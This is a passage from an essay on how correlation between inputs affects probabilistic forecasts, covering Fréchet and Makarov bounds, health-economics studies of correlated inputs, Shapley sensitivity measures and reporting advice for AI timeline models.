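A decision based on two results together depends on their joint probability. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that AI research is automated before 2030 and a 0.3 chance that takeoff lasts less than a year. The chance of both is 0.09 if the events are independent. With a normal copula, it is about 0.16 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 0.03 at −0.5. Each event has a probability of 0.3 in all three cases, so a reader who saw only the separate results would not notice the change.

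Some limits apply without any assumption about dependence. If events A and B have probabilities a and b, then

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b).

The upper limit holds because two events cannot both happen more often than the rarer one does. The lower limit holds because the chance that at least one happens is a + b − P(A and B), and that chance cannot exceed 1. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet, who proved in 1935 that no tighter limits are possible without information about the dependence. For two events, each with probability 0.3, the bounds are 0 and 0.3. The chance that at least one happens lies between max(a, b) and min(1, a + b), which is 0.3 to 0.6 here, compared with 0.51 under independence.

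Knowing only the sign of the dependence narrows the range. The chance of both events is between 0.09 and 0.3 if they cannot be negatively dependent, and between 0 and 0.09 if they cannot be positively dependent.

The bounds are sometimes enough to make a decision. Suppose each of two safeguards on an AI system has a 1% chance of failing. The chance that both fail is at most 1%, so a company that could accept a 2% risk would not need to study the dependence. But if the company needs the risk to be below 0.1%, the bounds are too wide to help, because they run from 0 to 1%. If the failures were independent, the chance of both would be 0.01%, but a flaw shared by both safeguards could raise it to 1%.

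Longer chains have wider bounds. If six steps each have a probability of 0.6, the chance that all six happen can be anywhere from 0 to 60%. That range includes both the 4.7% from independent steps and the 26.6% from two equally likely worldviews.

### Bounds on a whole forecast

Probability bounds analysis applies the same reasoning to entire distributions. It produces a probability box, a pair of cumulative curves that bound the true curve. Andrey Kolmogorov asked what these curves would be for a sum of two quantities with known marginals, and G. D. Makarov published the answer in 1981.

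Take any two numbers x and y that add up to z. If X is at most x and Y is at most y, then X + Y is at most z. The Fréchet lower limit therefore gives

P(X + Y ≤ z) ≥ F(x) + G(y) − 1.

In the other direction, X + Y can be at most z only if X is at most x or Y is at most y, so

P(X + Y ≤ z) ≤ F(x) + G(y).

Both statements hold for every such pair, so the analyst searches for the pair that makes each limit tightest. Logarithms turn a ratio into a difference, so the same method works for the gap-and-growth model. The next table uses the original version, with log standard deviations of 0.4 for the gap and 0.3 for growth.

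| Quantity | Independent | Normal copula, any correlation | Any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within 5 years | 17% | 0% to 25% | 0% to 49% |
| Chance of waiting more than 20 years | 3.3% | 0% to 9.5% | 0% to 19% |
| Median | 8 years | 8 years | 5.0 to 12.7 years |

Varying the correlation in a normal copula, even to its extremes, covers only about half of the possible range for the two probabilities and none of the range for the median. Ferson and colleagues point out that dispersive sampling also fails to cover the full range, although some analysts have mistaken it for an upper bound on risk.

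The bounds in the last column are too wide for most decisions because they allow dependence that nobody would expect. The chance of arrival within five years reaches 49% only if the smallest 31% of gaps never occur with the fastest 18% of growth rates, and each of these values is instead paired with a value of the other input that is just sufficient to meet the deadline. A different deadline would generally need a different pairing.

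Adding a known correlation may do little to narrow the bounds. In Ferson and colleagues' example of adding two whole numbers from 1 to 25, specifying a correlation of zero did not tighten the bounds in the tails at all, and a correlation of 0.5 left them almost as wide there. A correlation is an average over the whole joint distribution, so it only weakly constrains the probability in any one corner of it.

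For an AI forecast, the bounds are most useful for finding errors and for showing when a decision is safe however the inputs depend on each other. When the bounds are too wide to settle the decision, the forecaster has to judge which kinds of dependence are plausible, as in the four-run test.

### Evidence from health economics

Health economists have run comparisons of this kind more often than AI forecasters have. Their models estimate each treatment's net benefit, the value of the health gained minus the cost. They commonly measure health in quality-adjusted life-years, which are years of life weighted by their quality, and convert it into money using a threshold such as $100,000 per quality-adjusted life-year. Simulation then gives the chance that each treatment is the best choice and the expected value of perfect information, which is the most it would be worth paying to remove all uncertainty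 before choosing.

*Handling Input Correlations in Pharmacoeconomic Models* re-examined published models. In most of them, adding correlations left the preferred option unchanged but significantly changed the value of further information.

The mathematics suggests why. A decision-maker who wants the highest expected net benefit compares means, and correlation often has little effect on those. The value of information also depends on spread. Suppose the better option's advantage is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s. Perfect information is then worth

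s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s).

If the preferred option's advantage is normally distributed with a mean of $1,000 per patient and a standard deviation of $1,000, the expected value of perfect information is $83 per patient. If correlation among the inputs doubles the standard deviation to $2,000, that value rises to $396. The preferred option stays the same, but the probability that it is better falls from 84% to 69%.

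In *Investigating Input Correlation in Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis*, Taylor, Fewster and colleagues (2024) used a hypothetical model to test how correlation between inputs affects the chance that a treatment is cost-effective. The estimated cost per unit of health was similar with no, partial or full correlation, but the chance that the treatment was cost-effective varied from 61% to 93%. The result was always most certain when the inputs were treated as independent. If the mean advantage stayed the same and was roughly normal, a fall from 93% to 61% would mean that the standard deviation rose about fivefold. Changing from independence to perfect correlation has that effect on a sum of about 28 equally uncertain inputs.

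*Economic Evaluation Results Are Substantially Affected by Parameter Input Correlation*, by Barker, Fewster and colleagues, reports the same pattern, but it is a later paper from the same team and adds little independent evidence. The direction of the result also follows from the design. Taylor and colleagues gave positive correlations to inputs that moved the result in the same direction and negative ones to inputs that moved it in opposite directions, which by the sign rule always widens the distribution. Correlations between real inputs could have the opposite signs, and the independent run would then overstate the uncertainty.

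In both papers, the effect of correlation depends on how close the treatment is to the threshold. When the mean advantage is zero, a symmetric distribution gives a 50% chance that the treatment is better, whatever the distribution's width. When the mean advantage is very large, the chance is near 100% with or without correlation, so correlation matters most between these two cases.

The finding that the preferred option stays the same has clear counterexamples. Groeneveld, Glick and Schwartz (2004), in *Variable Correlation Substantially Influences Uncertainty and Value of Information Estimation*, compared two hypothetical treatments, A and B, at a threshold of $100,000.

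| Correlation assumed | Chance that B is the better choice | Value of perfect information per patient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | $10,353 |
| High between A's costs and benefits | 4% | $2,075 |
| High within and between both treatments | 36% | $18,063 |

Leaving out correlation would overstate the value of research fivefold in the second case and understate it by more than 40% in the third. A change from 77% to 4% is too large for a change in spread alone to explain, so the means probably changed too. A patient's lifetime cost is roughly the yearly cost times the years lived, and the mean of a product depends on the correlation between its factors.

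The second counterexample uses real medical data. In *Evaluating the cost-effectiveness of diagnostic tests in combination*, Novielli, Cooper and Sutton (2013) studied two ways of detecting blood clots in the leg: the Wells score, a clinical checklist, and D-dimer, a blood test. When they assumed that the tests performed independently, the best strategy was to treat patients with moderate or high Wells scores and give the others the blood test. This strategy had a 0.8 probability of being cost-effective. When they modelled the dependence, two other strategies were best, with a probability of 0.4. One used the blood test alone, and the other gave it only to patients with high scores and discharged the rest.

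The second analysis also included data on how the blood test performed at each Wells score, so dependence may not explain the whole change. Still, the choice depends directly on how well one test works among patients already sorted by the other, which is a conditional probability. Multi-step estimates of AI risk also depend on conditional probabilities.

For AI forecasts, these results suggest that correlation among inputs is least likely to change a choice based on the mean of a sum. It is more likely to change a choice that depends on a product, a joint probability or the chance of passing a threshold. It can also greatly change how much a forecaster should spend on learning more.

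### Sensitivity rankings with dependent inputs

To decide which input to study further, modellers often move each one from a low to a high value while keeping the others at their central values, then rank the inputs by how much the result changes. Ades, Claxton and Sculpher (2006), in *Evidence Synthesis, Parameter Correlation, and Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis*, object that when inputs are correlated, modellers cannot identify sets of values that are meaningfully extreme. For example, if fast growth usually comes with a large gap, fast growth with an average gap is an unusual combination.

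The gap-and-growth model shows how misleading the ranking can be. One standard deviation of the gap changes the logarithm of the wait by a₁ = 0.4, and one of growth changes it by a₂ = −0.3. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, give formulas for this case. Learning only the first input removes a share of the variance equal to

(a₁ + r·a₂)² / Var(result).

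The term r·a₂ appears because learning one input also changes what the forecaster expects the other to be. The following table compares independent inputs with inputs that have a correlation of 0.75.

| Share of variance | Gap | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | 64% | 36% |
| Correlation 0.75, learning this input alone | 44% | 0% |
| Correlation 0.75, learning this input after the other | 100% | 56% |
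| Correlation 0.75, Shapley effect | 72% | 28% |

Measuring only growth would not narrow the forecast, because faster growth would imply a larger gap and the two effects would cancel. The same measurement would be very valuable to someone who already knew the gap. Ranking the inputs by varying one at a time would still show growth as nearly as important as the gap.

The Shapley effect, adapted from a rule for dividing gains among partners, averages an input's contribution over every order in which the forecaster could learn the inputs. The effects are never negative and add up to 100%, which makes them easier to rank. They do not show what would happen if someone changed an input. Iooss and Prieur point out that a variable that does not appear in the model's formula can have a positive Shapley effect just because it is correlated with one that does.

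Dependence between inputs can reverse the sign of an effect, according to *Sensitivity analysis of high-dimensional models with correlated inputs* (Kardoš, Edeling and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's model of a cooling cup, a higher rate of heat loss makes the drink cooler if the room temperature stays the same. But when higher rates tend to occur in warmer rooms, drinks that lose heat at a higher rate also tend to end up warmer.

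When Tadepalli draws the inputs independently, growth in efficiency ranks well above growth in research effort. By the formula above, a correlation of roughly 0.5 between the two could make research effort almost uninformative on its own.

A simpler remedy is to rank groups of related inputs. *Costing malaria interventions from pilots to elimination programmes* used one random multiplier for each set of plausibly correlated inputs, then reported how much of the variation each of five broad categories explained. An AI forecast could similarly include one figure for the variation explained by all the inputs that investment drives.

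### What a model's authors should report

Groeneveld and colleagues recommend publishing the assumptions about correlation alongside the results. For an AI forecast, a reader needs four things to check them:

1. **The dependence itself.** This means the equations and shared drivers that link inputs, the full correlation matrix with its zeros, the type of correlation, the copula, and the correlations measured in the simulated draws.
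2. **The reasons.** Each non-zero entry needs one, and so does each zero between two influential inputs.
3. **The independent run.** It should appear next to the main results and cover the same probabilities and percentiles.
4. **Joint outputs.** Readers need these wherever they might use two results together, such as an arrival date and a length of takeoff.

Admitting that inputs are correlated doesn't show whether the correlation changes the conclusion. *Implications of Brexit on the effectiveness of the UK soft drinks industry* describes its assumption of independence as conservative and warns that it may overestimate the uncertainty. That is true only if the omitted correlations would, on balance, narrow the range of results. A second run with plausible correlations would have tested this.

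*Association between a regional reimbursement policy and treatment escalation*, a study of drugs for high blood pressure in the lungs, is more informative. It explains that its estimates for individual drugs came from one joint analysis and may be correlated, but the covariances were unavailable. The researchers therefore varied the combined effect by 25% in either direction instead of drawing each estimate separately. The 25% is arbitrary, but a reader can see how it was used and substitute another value.

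AI modellers differ in how much they report about dependence. Neither Lifland and Jurkovic's description of their method nor the instructions for Davidson's model gives the correlation values. The AI Futures Project does give a useful joint result, the shares of runs with strong feedback (17% and 35%).

For two yes-or-no results, four numbers describe the joint distribution completely. In the earlier example, they are 12% for early automation and a short takeoff together, 18% for early automation alone, 13% for a short takeoff alone, and 57% for neither. For anything more detailed, the best format is the simulation output, with one row per draw listing every input and result. A file with 10,000 draws and 20 columns has only 200,000 numbers, and a reader could use it to calculate any joint probability, shuffle the inputs for a new run that treats them as independent, or give more weight to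 the draws they find most plausible.
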